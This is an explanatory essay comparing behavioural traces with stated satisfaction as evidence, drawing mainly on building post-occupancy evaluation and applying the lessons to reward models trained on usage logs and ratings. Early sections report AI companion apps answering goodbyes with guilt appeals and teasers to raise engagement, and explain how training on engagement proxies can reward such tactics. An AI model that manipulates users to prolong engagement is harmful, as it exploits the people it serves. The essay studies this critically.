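# Behavioral traces versus stated satisfaction as training signals for AI

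## What people do and what they say as two kinds of evidence

People who use a thing leave two kinds of evidence about whether it serves them. A behavioral trace is a record or physical sign of what someone did, such as a path worn across a lawn, a thermostat turned up, a click or a return visit. Stated satisfaction is what a person says about it in a survey, rating or interview. Architects and social scientists have collected both in finished buildings since the 1960s. Companies that build AI systems now collect both from their users and train the systems on them, so it matters that the two often disagree.

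In 2015, the shared-office company WeWork wanted to know which of its meeting rooms members preferred. Davis (2016), in *Evaluating Buildings with Computation and Machine Learning*, describes how WeWork's research team compared 158,000 bookings of 728 rooms with 23,140 ratings, which members gave on a scale of one to five when a pop-up asked about the room they had just used. A room's rating had no statistically significant relation to how much of the peak day members booked it or how far ahead they booked. Busier buildings even tended to score lower. Davis suggests that members give a four or five unless something is wrong at that moment, such as a whiteboard marker running out, and that heavy use makes such problems more likely. The team decided to trust the bookings. That seems reasonable, though members don't choose rooms only by preference, because a group of ten will reserve the room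 that seats ten even if they dislike it.

With chatbots, the two kinds of evidence can disagree in the opposite direction. Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and many earn more the longer people stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 1,200 goodbyes to popular companion apps, with a language model playing the user. In 37% of cases the app answered with a guilt appeal, a teaser about something the user was about to miss, or a similar tactic. In controlled chats with American adults, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. A company that looked only at its logs would count this as a success. But curiosity and anger drove the extra engagement, not enjoyment, and in a separate experiment the same tactics left people feeling manipulated and more inclined to quit the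 app. The results show that a message can keep people chatting even though it is the kind of message they resent. They do not prove that the people who stayed longest minded most, because different experiments measured engagement and resentment.

### Post-occupancy evaluation

Building researchers use a method called post-occupancy evaluation (POE), which Preiser (2001), in *The Evolution of Post-Occupancy Evaluation*, defines as the systematic and rigorous evaluation of a building after people have occupied it for some time. Unlike a technical inspection, POE is concerned with the occupants. A building can pass every engineering test and still be a bad place to work.

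Post-occupancy evaluation began with people who had little say in what architects built for them. Metropolis' *Going Beyond the Punchlist* names as possibly the first formal example a 1967 study of student housing, *Dorms at Berkeley*, by the architects Sim Van der Ryn and Murray Silverstein. They watched how students used the dormitories and also talked to them. The two kinds of evidence agreed, as shared spaces were underused and one student called the place "as homey as a Greyhound bus depot." Vischer's *Post-Occupancy Evaluation* (2001) traces the field to efforts in Britain, France, Canada and the United States to improve subsidized housing by learning from its users. Zimring and Rosenheck's *Post-Occupancy Evaluations and Organizational Learning* (2001) says that early researchers wanted to represent the "nonpaying" client, who uses a building but didn't commission it. In the 1960s,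 the Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA) also included a "Stage M – Feedback" in its first Plan of Work, a standard sequence of stages for a building project, according to the RIBA Journal.

Evaluators today may interview occupants, walk through the building with a checklist, and measure temperature, light, noise and air quality, but they rely mostly on questionnaires. Li, Froese and Brager (2018), in *Post-occupancy evaluation*, reviewed 146 projects published since 2010 and found occupant surveys in 82% of them, thermal measurements such as temperature in 42%, and acoustic measurements in 14%. Only a few projects used window sensors or location tracking to follow what occupants did. So POE as researchers usually practice it collects plenty of evidence about stated satisfaction and rather little about behavior. Most of its instruments measure the room, and an evaluator can learn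 little from a reading of 27°C about whether the office serves its occupants until someone complains or opens a window. Preiser reserves the name "diagnostic" for the most thorough evaluations, which correlate physical measurements with occupants' responses.

Most buildings never receive a post-occupancy evaluation (POE). Archinect's *survey discovers few architecture firms seem to care what users think* quotes a 2020 survey of large British practices in which 4% always carried out a POE and a quarter never did. *Post occupancy evaluation in architecture* (Hay, Samuel and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier survey in which only 3% of practices regularly did so for housing. One American practitioner's informed guess, given to Metropolis, was that it would be surprising if more than 1% of projects nationally received one.

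Buildings are rarely evaluated after people move in, even though RIBA's *Post Occupancy Evaluation* puts the cost at 0.1% to 0.25% of a project's total. Vischer explains that nobody has budgeted for it. The money is not in the architect's fee, the construction bid, the move-in budget or the operating budget, and by the time the occupants arrive the design team has gone on to other work. An evaluation may also find faults, and designers do not enjoy having outsiders judge their work. Stevenson, in *Building Performance Evaluation in Education*, reports that some British insurers do not allow professionals to evaluate their own buildings at all.

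### How an AI system learns from people

A chatbot's operator can gather one kind of evidence much more easily. The usage log, the stored record of what users did, grows with every conversation, even if no one plans to evaluate anything. Turning that log or a set of ratings into a change in the system's behavior takes three steps.

Developers begin with labels, which are records that mark one output as good or as better than another. A label may come from a paid rater who chooses between two replies to the same question, from a user who clicks a thumbs-up, or from the log, if the developers decide to rate replies higher when people kept chatting afterward than when they left.

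There are never enough labels to cover everything a system might write, so developers next train a reward model, a second model that predicts the labels. It takes in a question and a reply and gives out a number, r, for how good the reply is. For labels that compare two replies, the standard formula turns the two numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives reply A a score of 2 and reply B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts that people will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82. If the next label favors A, training widens the gap between the scores a little. If it favors B, training narrows the gap about four and a half times as strongly, because the prediction error is 0.82 rather than 0.18. After many thousands of comparisons, the scores come to reproduce the pattern of choices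 in the labels.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same 82%. A reward model trained this way therefore learns which of two replies people would pick, but it cannot learn from those picks alone whether either reply was good.

In the last step, the AI system writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a training procedure called reinforcement learning adjusts the system to make high-scoring replies more likely. No person needs to look at these replies. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, notes that developers also use preferences generated by other AI models, and that some methods build preferences into the system directly.

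The score is a measurable proxy for what the developers want, and the formula doesn't define "preferred." r estimates whatever the comparisons record, which could be the judgments of careful raters or which goodbye message kept people typing. In the second case, the guilt appeal gets the higher score. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, a 2026 paper on evaluating AI systems in use, similarly argues that operational data such as clicks and retention can show a company whether the system meets the company's goals, but not whether it supports the user's.

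### A scale from trace to judgment

In the signals that AI developers can collect, the two kinds of evidence are less separate than they have looked so far. It helps to order the common signals by how much of the user's activity is evaluation, from none to nearly all.

| Signal | A favorable reading | A less favorable one |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | The user is absorbed | The user is stuck |
| Return visit | The last answer helped | The last answer failed, or the visit is a habit |
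| Rephrased question | The user wants to go further | The reply missed the point |
| Copied answer | The user has a use for the text | The user doubts it and wants to check it elsewhere |
| Thumbs-up | The reply was right | The reply was pleasant |
| Survey answer | The product serves the user well | The user is being polite |
| Verdict weeks later | The advice worked out | Things went well for some other reason |

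A user who rephrases a question is writing about the problem and doesn't mean the words as a review, so the order of the table is not simply clicks first and words later. Researchers call an evaluation inferred from such behavior implicit feedback. At the bottom of the table is reflective judgment, a considered verdict that a person gives with time and relevant information, often after the consequences are known. It is by far the scarcest signal because someone has to go back and ask for it, perhaps weeks later, whereas session length is available for every session.

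The order follows how far the person means to evaluate. It is not a ranking by accuracy, as the right-hand column should make clear.

A thumbs-up falls between the two kinds of evidence because it is both an act and a statement. It is a momentary rating that means something like "this was good," but it is also a logged click that someone took the trouble to make. The WeWork pop-up drew about one rating for every seven bookings, and the members who answered may have differed from those who did not. Complaints are also both acts and statements. Davis also analyzed about 180,000 requests that WeWork members had sent to staff, and observed that people write in about things they think someone can fix, such as the temperature, and do not write in when all is well. Interpreting these messages therefore requires considering both what they say and what led someone to send them.

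It can also be unclear what a thumbs-up or thumbs-down refers to. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, compared thumbs-up rates for ordinary conversations with those in which the AI risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. The paper cautions that each rating applied to a whole conversation, so it could not show which reply had pleased the user, and that nobody knew how the same user would have rated a different reply. It also found lower approval where there were signs that the user's values or actions had actually shifted. It attributes this to the regret that users often expressed in those conversations, so a user who gave a rating before feeling regret would presumably have chosen a thumbs-up.

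Ratings also depend on when people give them, even if the question stays the same. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), about 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each conversation. Some got a version tuned to be warm and to seek a relationship, and others got a cooler one. In the first session, people rated the warm version 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. The later ratings came from people who knew the chatbot better, and a developer who collected ratings only on the first day would have judged the warm version much too favorably.

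### Revealed and stated preference

Economists draw a similar distinction between revealed and stated preferences. An observer infers a revealed preference from a choice. For example, someone who buys coffee when tea is available at the same price presumably prefers coffee. Paul Samuelson introduced this approach in 1938, partly so that economists could study demand without making claims about what goes on in people's heads. A stated preference is what a person reports when asked, and economists rely on such reports for things that nobody buys in a shop, such as a cleaner river. Inferring a preference from a choice depends on the buyer knowing what is on offer, being free to take the alternative, and choosing in line with their own aims.

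AI research has adopted much of this. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2024 critique, methods based on preferences dominate both the theory and the practice of making AI systems behave as people want, and they draw on the theory of rational choice. IEAI describes such methods as working from revealed preferences, while warning that people's actions may not reflect their actual desires. But the borrowed term can mislead, because a paid rater who picks the better of two replies does not have to live with the reply and so does not reveal a preference the way a shopper does. The pick is closer to an answer on a survey, so this report treats it as stated satisfaction.

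### Buildings and AI systems as an analogy

Occupied buildings are a useful analogy for deployed chatbots because building researchers have decades of practice in both asking people about buildings and watching them use them. Davis has already drawn part of this analogy in the opposite direction. Davis observed that Google had learned to use the websites people visited to predict which advertisements they would prefer, without surveying them, and proposed that architects use the "data exhaust" of buildings, such as booking records, in the same way.

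The analogy works for the evidence but much less well for how the evidence is used. WeWork's staff looked at the bookings, judged what they meant, and picked rooms to upgrade. If they misread the data, they might have refurbished the wrong room. Unlike a meeting room, a chatbot trained on its usage log changes its behavior in whatever way raises the score, including ways nobody at the company would have chosen.

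## What observed use of buildings reveals and hides

WeWork's researchers decided to trust what members booked over how they rated it. William H. Whyte, an American writer on city life, came to a similar view in the 1970s by filming office workers at lunch. New York City was letting developers build ten extra square feet of offices for every square foot of public plaza, and by 1972 the policy had produced about 20 acres of plazas. Most stood nearly empty. Whyte (1980), in *The Social Life of Small Urban Spaces*, reports that they averaged four sitters per 1,000 square feet in the middle of the lunch hour on a beautiful day. A few drew far more people. On a good day, 150 people would be sitting, sunbathing and picnicking on the plaza of the Seagram Building.

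Whyte's group set out to learn why. They studied 16 plazas and three small parks, using time-lapse cameras and marking on maps where every person sat. They also interviewed people, but they mostly watched.

Whyte's group found that people at Seagram liked to sit near the corners of the steps, where the main walking routes met, even though people say they want an "escape" or an "oasis" in such places. Sometimes so many sat there that pedestrians had to pick their way through. The most fervent embraces the group filmed took place out front, although interviewees had said to look for lovers in the secluded spots at the back. The group also plotted every conversation of a minute or longer at several street corners. Most of the talkers stood in the middle of the pedestrian flow and were jostled, although there was free space along the buildings. Whyte concluded that other people are the strongest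 attraction, and that questionnaires can mislead because hardly anyone would say they like sitting in a crowd.

The films are good evidence of where people sit, but weaker evidence that people are wrong about themselves. Whyte compared how people generally talk with where plaza users sat, and did not match one person's answer with the same person's seat. Someone who wanted a retreat may have eaten lunch elsewhere and never appeared on film. Whyte also admits that the group never worked out why people stop to talk in the middle of foot traffic.

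Whyte was also careful about which observations to count as preferences. When a plaza is jammed, people sit wherever they can, so the best clues come from off-peak hours, when they have a choice. At Seagram, a ledge under the trees at the rear looked the least crowded, but people kept using it when the other ledges were empty, and over a whole day it was the best-used part of the plaza. Whyte also took a high share of people in groups as a sign of deliberate choice, since two or three people who go somewhere together have usually decided to. On five of the busiest plazas, about 45% of people were in groups, compared with 32% on five of the least used.

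Even careful observation shows only how people choose among the options they have. Whyte found that a good new plaza quickly gives people new habits, such as eating lunch outdoors. An observer counting outdoor lunches in Chicago's business district before the First National Bank opened its plaza would have found little sign of demand.

### Places that stand empty

An empty room or garden is sometimes a failure, but people also stay away from places they would like. Hospital gardens are a well-studied example.

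A children's hospital in San Diego built a garden to reduce stress and restore hope and energy among patients, families and staff. Whitehouse and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluating a children's hospital garden environment*, studied it by watching visitors and by surveying and interviewing people. Those who used the garden found it restorative, and using it was associated with greater satisfaction. But people used it less often, and less effectively, than the hospital had intended. Most of the families surveyed elsewhere in the hospital did not know the garden existed. A count of visitors alone would not have revealed this, and might have persuaded the hospital that families didn't want a garden.

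Ignorance was only part of the explanation, since children, parents and many staff also asked for more trees and more for children to do. A better sign at the elevator would have helped only with the ignorance.

A later survey covered five gardens at three children's hospitals in Texas. According to a summary by the Center for Health Design, an American organization that follows research on hospital buildings, 70 staff members and 76 relatives and other visitors filled in at least part of it. Nearly 60% of the family members said they never walked in the garden. Their reasons for not visiting included not knowing it existed (27%), being too busy (25%) and their child's condition (25%). Among staff, 46% said they were too busy. The 27% figure is odd, as the summary notes, because people picked up the survey at the garden entrances and in family rooms next to the gardens, so they almost certainly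 knew about the garden by the time they answered. Perhaps they meant that they hadn't known earlier. A survey handed out beside a garden will probably understate how many people in the building have never heard of it.

*Usability of Outdoor Spaces in Children's Hospitals*, a dissertation on five Texas hospital gardens, ranked the gardens by design quality, satisfaction, and how often and how long people visited. Gardens with better shade, seating and planting ranked higher on both satisfaction and use. Behavioral traces and stated satisfaction agree in this case, but five gardens is a small sample, and all were in a state where shade is unusually valuable.

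Vander Poel and Griffin (2017), in *Aligning The Design Intent*, studied a third-floor terrace garden next to a children's cancer unit in Portland, Oregon. A sensor on the entrance door recorded 2,168 openings over about five weeks, and an observer followed 41 people on seven days. The architects had set aside the far end of the garden for staff, with its own door from the hospital. No staff used that area. The hospital had closed off the door because it could let in contamination that would endanger children on chemotherapy, and the area had no shelter from the weather. Staff stayed near the main entrance, which had tables and a canopy. The door count alone could not have shown where staff went or why, or even how many people visited, because one person can open a door several times.

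The observer also saw no child playing in the play area. That is much weaker evidence, because it rests on 41 people observed on weekdays between nine and five, and the garden is open until eleven at night. The observer did see patients and visitors walk the length of the garden and back in a loop that took about four minutes, a use the architects had not planned and a questionnaire would probably not have asked about. Vander Poel and Griffin suggest that a future garden could have a proper looped path.

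Some use leaves no trace. The architects gave the children's infusion rooms a view of the planting, and a child can look at it for an hour without opening the door. Vander Poel and Griffin deliberately left such passive use out of their study.

### Controls people use when something is wrong

Heavy use can also mislead. People turn up a thermostat because they are cold, so if they do it all day, the building may be failing to keep them comfortable.

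Building researchers distinguish three meanings of "control," following work by Paciuk in 1990. Al-Atrash, Hellwig and Wagner (2018) explain them in *Personal control over indoor climate in office buildings in a Mediterranean climate*. Available control is access to a means of adjustment, such as a window that opens. Exercised control is how often occupants use it. Perceived control is how far they believe they can bring about the change they want.

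Paciuk applied these distinctions to 511 workstations in ten offices. People who felt more in control at their workstation were more satisfied with their working environment, as Sakellaris, Saraga and colleagues (2019) report in *Personal Control of the Indoor Environment in Offices*. This result concerns perceived control, so it does not show that people who open the window more often are happier. Sakellaris and colleagues also describe an analysis of 64 European office buildings. Occupants were more comfortable when they felt in control of temperature, ventilation and noise, but their comfort had no significant relation to most kinds of access, such as having windows that open. Access to controls, exercised control and perceived control can therefore differ, and a sensor on a window measures only exercised control.

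People also tend to be slow to use their controls. *The ambivalence of personal control over indoor climate* (Hellwig, Schweiker and Boerstra, 2020) summarizes research in which occupants put up with discomfort for a while before acting, then often overcompensated or used whichever control was easiest to adjust. A log of window openings is therefore partly a delayed record of discomfort.

If people adjust things when they are uncomfortable, an untouched control should mean that they are comfortable. Al-Atrash and colleagues tested this with 119 office workers in three buildings in Amman, Jordan. Over four seasons, participants answered questions twice a week for two or three weeks at a time. One question asked what they had done in the last few hours to windows, doors, blinds, fans, heaters and thermostats. Most of the time they had done nothing, and in shared and open-plan offices in spring,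 "no adjustment" made up 62% of the answers.

The researchers then asked why. In spring, 69% to 79% of the reasons, depending on the type of office, belonged to a group they called "no need to change," and the most common single reason was that the person was comfortable enough. In summer, this group made up 93% of the reasons given by people with their own office. In open-plan offices in winter, it made up only 40%, while 54% of the reasons were that people did not expect to succeed: adjusting would not have helped, the control was already at its limit, or colleagues or management might have objected. Depending on the office, an untouched thermostat could therefore mean that people were comfortable or that they had given up on changing the temperature.

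Even the reassuring figures are slightly too favorable. "No need to change" included the answer that the person wanted to try other controls first, which an uncomfortable person could easily have given. The participants were also fairly contented volunteers, 92% of whom rated the temperature at the middle of the comfort scale or better. Still, the general pattern is plausible, and Al-Atrash and colleagues draw a sensible practical conclusion from it: a building owner should not remove controls just because people seldom use them. Occupants most wanted thermostats and windows that open, and a person can value such a window without ever opening it.

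An office in Brisbane illustrates the opposite mistake, which is to read use of a feature as a sign that the design is working. Healey (2013), in *Unforgivable*, studied a "green" building whose occupants worked in environmental management and could open its windows and louvers whenever they liked. The designers meant them to adapt the building to the weather, so open windows would have given a designer some reason to be pleased. But one of the 11 occupants Healey interviewed explained, "Usually we only open up the windows because the air conditioning's not working." The air conditioning broke down often, mostly in summer, and breakdowns dominated the interviews.

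Whether the air conditioning was running also revealed little about what staff preferred. In winter, they often turned it off because it blew cold air across the floor. At other times, they had to run it in the whole open-plan office because someone was meeting in the boardroom, which had no other ventilation. Healey describes their adjustments as choices of the "least worst" option. On one winter day, when the windows were closed and the temperature was in the range that a standard model predicts to be comfortable, nine of the 16 people Healey tested found the conditions unacceptable. Eleven interviews in one troubled building can't establish how common this is, but they show that an open window doesn't necessarily mean people like fresh air.

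A control may also fail to do anything, so a record that someone pressed a switch may be a record of a failed attempt. In an experiment that Hellwig and colleagues describe, participants had no control over a ceiling fan, a control that worked, or a weak control that moved much less air at the desk because the researchers had reversed the fan's rotation. Participants preferred the working control and rated the weak one about the same as having none, or slightly lower. In Dutch offices, people with ineffective controls complained even more than people without any.

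Frequent use is not always a bad sign. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) collected 922 responses in a Chinese dormitory that at first had only natural ventilation and later added mechanical systems. During the first period, how much control residents exercised influenced how much they felt they had. So people may open a window because they are uncomfortable, and also learn from doing so that they can do something about it. Which of these matters more presumably depends on whether opening the window helps.

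### Habit and other people

The evidence so far is about people who act because of the temperature or the layout, but much everyday behavior has little to do with either. People sit where they sat yesterday, or where their friends are.

"Activity-based" offices are a good place to study this because they depend on people moving around. Nobody has an assigned desk, and workers are supposed to switch between areas for concentration, meetings, phone calls and so on as their tasks change. If the design works as intended, workers who switch more should get more out of the office.

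Hoendervanger, De Been and colleagues (2016), in *Flexibility in use*, compared how often workers switched workspaces with how satisfied they were, using answers from 3,189 workers at seven organizations. Of these workers, 48% switched less than once a week or never, and only 4% switched several times a day. On a ten-point scale, those 4% rated both the office concept and its support for their productivity about 0.7 points above the average. Across all the groups, however, the relation between switching and satisfaction was not statistically significant.

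There are other reasons to be cautious about the 0.7-point difference. The researchers compared seven groups with the average on three measures of satisfaction. Two of these 21 comparisons were significant, but about one in 20 will look significant by chance. Satisfaction also did not rise steadily with switching. The roughly 1% of workers who switched once during the day gave ratings about 0.7 to 0.8 points below average, although such a small group may well be unrepresentative. In addition, 2,222 of the respondents worked for a single company in Brussels. Satisfaction was much more clearly related to the location of the office than to switching.

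The workers' reasons are more informative than the averages. Among those who switched several times a day, 90% said another place suited their activity better. Among those who switched less than once a week, the most common reason was that someone else had taken their favorite place. A worker using the office as intended and one who had lost a seat would look the same to an observer, since both would pick up a laptop and walk across the office.

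Staying put was just as ambiguous. Of the workers who never switched, 44% said there was no reason to, and the same share said they always used the same place, which doesn't do much to explain the habit. Across the whole sample, common reasons for not moving were having to carry things (38%), ending up far from one's unit (32%) and having to readjust the furniture (30%). The most common reason for moving was to sit near colleagues. None of these reasons has much to do with whether a desk suits the task.

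All this rests on what workers said they did, because Hoendervanger and colleagues did not track anyone. They warn that people are poor at recalling automatic behavior and that some may have counted only moves between desks, not trips to a meeting room. Their switching figures are therefore self-reports rather than behavioral traces, and data from occupancy sensors could help check their accuracy.

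A later study, *Perceived Fit and User Behavior in Activity-Based Work Environments* (2021), relied less on workers' memory by using experience sampling, in which people answer short questions repeatedly during their working days. Workers who switched places more often felt that their workplace fitted their task better, but only if they seldom changed activity. This was unexpected, since the theory behind these offices is that people with varied work should gain the most from moving. For solitary work that needed high concentration, people reported a better fit in closed settings than in open ones.

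*The role of switching frequency, task variety and motivation in activity-based working* surveyed 206 employees and found that the link between switching and fit depended jointly on how varied their work was and how far their switching was self-motivated. This makes sense because choosing to move to a quiet room is very different from moving because a colleague is shouting into a phone. A sensor under the desk would record the same departure in both cases, so it could not detect the motivation.

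The presence of other people also restrains behavior, even when nothing is forbidden. Hellwig and colleagues describe an experiment by Schweiker and Wagner in which participants could all adjust the same office controls through a web page and only the number of people in the room varied. With more people present, participants used the controls less and were comfortable only at a lower room temperature, probably because they had to negotiate over the blind or the fan. An analyst who took the fewer adjustments as a sign of comfort would have reached the opposite of the right conclusion.

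### Blinds that stay where they are

Whyte filmed people as they made choices, but many traces show only that someone made a choice at some point. If a blind is down, someone may have lowered it this morning or last winter.

The usual account is that people lower a blind against glare and then leave it down. *Shade Use Behavior*, a page by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, says occupants forget to raise the shade later, which leaves the room gloomy and the lights on. If this is right, blinds that are down on a dull afternoon may reflect earlier discomfort, and an observer would be wrong to infer from them that the occupants dislike daylight.

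Photographs show that people seldom adjust their window shades. Kapsis, O'Brien and Athienitis (2013), in *Time-Lapse Photography and Image Recognition to Monitor Occupant-Controlled Shade Patterns*, photographed more than 1,200 windows of a Montreal office tower every hour on three sunny working days, in January, May and December. Occupants never adjusted 72% of the shades during the observations. The average share of window area covered hardly changed during the day or between the three days, and it did not follow the amount of sunlight. It did vary with direction, from 60% on the most north-facing side to 84% on the most south-facing side. Occupants seemed to set their shades for the sun their window usually gets rather than the sun at that moment.

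Longer observation supports this reading. *Factors influencing occupants' blind-control behaviour in a naturally ventilated office building* followed one building for 16 months and found that the height and strength of the sun were the main influences on blind use, and that occupants' preferred blind positions reflected a long-term impression of sunlight. The two findings are compatible because occupants can adjust blinds with the seasons without responding to passing clouds. The position of a blind reflects past conditions, but it is hard to say how far back those conditions go.

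But a blind that stays still may be where the occupant wants it. The best evidence comes from an experiment in *Window Blinds as a Potential Energy Saver* (Rubin, Collins and Tibbott, 1978). In October, February and July, the researchers photographed about 700 office blinds at the National Bureau of Standards in Maryland, where they worked. In each season, occupants moved no more than 50 of them during an ordinary week. Then, over a weekend, the researchers raised all the blinds they could on four facades, lowered and closed them on four others, and left four facades unchanged.

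Many people moved their blinds back, which they would have had little reason to do if the old positions had been mere leftovers. Of the blinds that occupants moved once in the following week, more than half had been moved by nine o'clock on Monday morning. By the end of the week, 55% of the blinds in the raised group and 60% of those in the lowered group were in their original positions. At least these people had wanted their blinds where they were, even when they had not moved them for days.

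The experiment also produced good evidence for inertia. About 30% of the blinds in the raised group ended the week higher than they had started, and most of those, roughly a quarter of the group, were exactly where the researchers had left them. Some occupants may have found that they liked the extra light, and others perhaps didn't care enough to get up. Anyone who photographed the building two weeks later would have assumed that the occupants had chosen these positions.

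Neither set of photographs shows why a particular blind was down. Kapsis and colleagues suspect that people lower the shade to about the horizon to block the bright sky while keeping the view below it, but they acknowledge that only interviews could test this, and they held none. The weather is not a reliable guide either. LBNL's page shows shades down on a cloudy day, and the caption attributes this to glare from the sky, so the reason for lowering them may still have been present. To show that a blind had stayed down after the reason for lowering it was gone, a researcher would need to measure the light at the desk and ask the person sitting there, or raise the blind and wait to see whether the person lowers it again.

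### Finding out what a trace means

More generally, one further observation can often rule out some of the possible meanings of a trace, and it need not take much effort.

| Trace | Possible meanings | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A crowded ledge at noon | People like the spot, or the other seats were full | Where people sit when the plaza is half empty |
| An empty garden | People don't want it, don't know of it, can't get to it, or enjoy it through a window | Whether people elsewhere in the building know of it, whether the doors open, and who looks out at it |
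| Many door openings | Many visitors, or a few who go in and out | A few hours of counting people by eye |
| An open window | Someone wants fresh air, or the air conditioning has failed | Repair records, and the temperature before the window opened |
| An untouched thermostat | People are comfortable, the control does nothing, or colleagues would object | Whether the control works, and what people in shared rooms say about using it |
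| The same desk every day | It suits the work, moving is a nuisance, or friends sit nearby | What the person does when someone else takes the desk |
| Frequent moves between desks | People find the right place for each task, or noise and lost seats drive them out | The person's reason, asked at the time of the move |
| A lowered blind | There is glare now, there was glare last month, or the occupant likes it that way | The light at the desk, and whether the occupant lowers the blind again after someone raises it |

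## What occupant satisfaction scores reveal and hide

Evaluators often can't tell why a blind is down or a garden is empty without asking someone. They mostly use standard questionnaires, which let them compare one building's answers with those from hundreds of others. The scores depend on who answers, when they answer, and how the questions are worded, so they are less precise than they look.

### How a building gets its score

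The Building Use Studies (BUS) survey began in 1985 as part of the first British study of "sick" buildings, those that seemed to make their occupants ill. Usable Buildings' *BUS occupant survey method* explains that a researcher usually hands out paper questionnaires in the morning and collects them the same afternoon. Occupants mark most answers on a scale of 1 to 7, and the building's score is the average. All versions of the questionnaire share ten core scales, so researchers can compare each building with others in a database, which held 450 non-domestic buildings in 17 countries when Usable Buildings wrote its guide.

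In one example from the guide, 47 people rated the summer air in their building from 1 (dry) to 7 (humid). Twenty-five chose the midpoint of 4, 17 chose a drier score and five a more humid one, for an average of 3.47. The average for the British benchmark buildings was 3.74, and this building ranked at the 26th percentile. An evaluator would conclude that the air is on the dry side, although more than half of the occupants found it neither dry nor humid.

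An average score can hide discomfort when both ends of the scale are bad. On a seven-point scale from too hot to too cold, an office where everyone is comfortable averages 4, and so does one where half the staff are sweating and the other half are freezing.

On scales where higher is better, evaluators compare the score with both the benchmark and the midpoint. *Pre-Survey Primer* (Leaman, 2016) explains that a building cannot get a "green" result for anything its occupants rate below the midpoint, even if it beats most other buildings. In its example, perceived control over cooling, only one building in the dataset earned a green. This rule is sensible because otherwise a poor office could look good just by scoring higher than other poor offices.

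The other widely used survey is an online one from the Center for the Built Environment (CBE) at the University of California, Berkeley. People who say they are dissatisfied with something, such as the temperature, get follow-up questions about the cause. Graham, Parkinson and Schiavon (2021), in *Lessons learned from 20 years of CBE's occupant surveys*, analyzed answers from more than 90,000 people in about 900 buildings. Overall, 68% were satisfied with their workspace. Respondents were most satisfied with how easy it was to interact with colleagues (75%), the amount of light (74%) and cleanliness (71%).

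A second analysis of the Berkeley database is gloomier. Parkinson, Schiavon and colleagues (2023), in *Common sources of occupant dissatisfaction with workspace environments in 600 office buildings*, found that 81% of respondents were dissatisfied with at least one aspect of their workspace, and 67% with more than one. The two results are compatible, since a person can like an office and hate its acoustics. But a landlord or a tenants' group could honestly give very different impressions of the same database, depending on whether they quoted the 68% or the 81%.

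Some evidence suggests that scores reflect the building and not just people's moods. Bunn (2022), in *Longitudinal occupant satisfaction studies*, compared BUS surveys of seven British buildings taken three to 21 years apart, with 2,307 responses and an average response rate of 82%. A building's pattern of scores tended to stay the same until something about the building or its use changed. Staff had turned over between surveys, so different people were giving similar answers. But the claim is hard to disprove, because something always changes in an office over a decade, so a researcher looking for the cause of a changed score will usually find one.

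### What people put up with

Surveys add the most where people have nothing to adjust. An office worker can turn down a thermostat but can't silence a colleague's phone call, and someone who can't concentrate may just stay at the desk. In the Berkeley data, 54% of people were dissatisfied with sound privacy, compared with 39% for temperature and 34% for noise level. Parkinson and colleagues found that acoustics were the most common source of dissatisfaction, particularly people talking, phones, and the lack of speech privacy. People in open-plan offices with low partitions or none were almost twice as likely to complain about their workspace as people in private offices.

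*Impact of indoor environmental quality (IEQ) factors on occupant evaluation of workspaces* found that noise and lack of privacy in open-plan offices reduced occupants' satisfaction more than easier communication with colleagues increased it. A company that only counted conversations would have recorded the benefit without detecting the larger loss.

Surveys can also pick up the effect of one person's behavior on others. Goins and Moezzi (2012), in *Links between occupant complaint handling and building performance*, used the Berkeley survey in two American office buildings. In the smaller building, 58% of occupants unhappy with the temperature complained that other people adjusted the thermostat, compared with 2% in the wider database. That 58% represents few people, because only 57 occupants answered the overall question and only the dissatisfied ones saw the follow-up. Still, the thermostat's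 log would have shown only that someone was using it.

Surveys also record discomfort that people have not yet acted on. Leaman and Bordass (2007), in *Are users more tolerant of 'green' buildings?*, write that building users adapt, compromise with colleagues and react only at a "crisis of discomfort." In their experience, 30% to 40% of a building's occupants are commonly dissatisfied, and even in the best buildings 5% to 10% are unhappy with something. Many of these people will not have touched a control that day, but they can still report their dissatisfaction in a survey.

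Dissatisfied occupants don't necessarily complain. Goins and Moezzi distinguish complaints that people volunteer from those that a survey requests. Occupants may keep quiet because they see no benefit in complaining, don't know whom to tell, or fear the social consequences. Managers can also make complaints go away without fixing anything, for instance by telling an occupant that the problem doesn't exist. So a building may have few complaints because it is good or because its manager discourages them.

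A questionnaire gets around this reluctance, but the researcher chooses the questions. As Goins and Moezzi point out, the questions may cover features occupants hardly care about and miss what annoys them every day. In both buildings they studied, 89% of respondents were satisfied overall, but occupants still left 1,820 written comments, which Goins and Moezzi count as volunteered complaints.

### Complaints about something else

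Employees have few chances to say what they think of their workplace, and they lose nothing by ticking "dissatisfied", so some may use a questionnaire about the air conditioning to protest against their employer.

Deuble and de Dear (2014), in *Is it hot in here or is it just me?*, looked for this in two academic office buildings at a Sydney university. One was naturally ventilated, and the other was "mixed-mode," with both windows that open and air conditioning. They ran a post-occupancy questionnaire and a separate thermal comfort questionnaire in parallel, and measured the indoor climate with instruments. In the post-occupancy questionnaire, occupants reported high dissatisfaction, especially in the mixed-mode building, but the measurements did not support such harsh scores. People in the naturally ventilated building were also more tolerant of the temperature, even though their building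 was significantly warmer. Deuble and de Dear concluded that occupants had exaggerated their discomfort, and that people use such surveys as a "vehicle for complaint" about workplace issues unrelated to the building.

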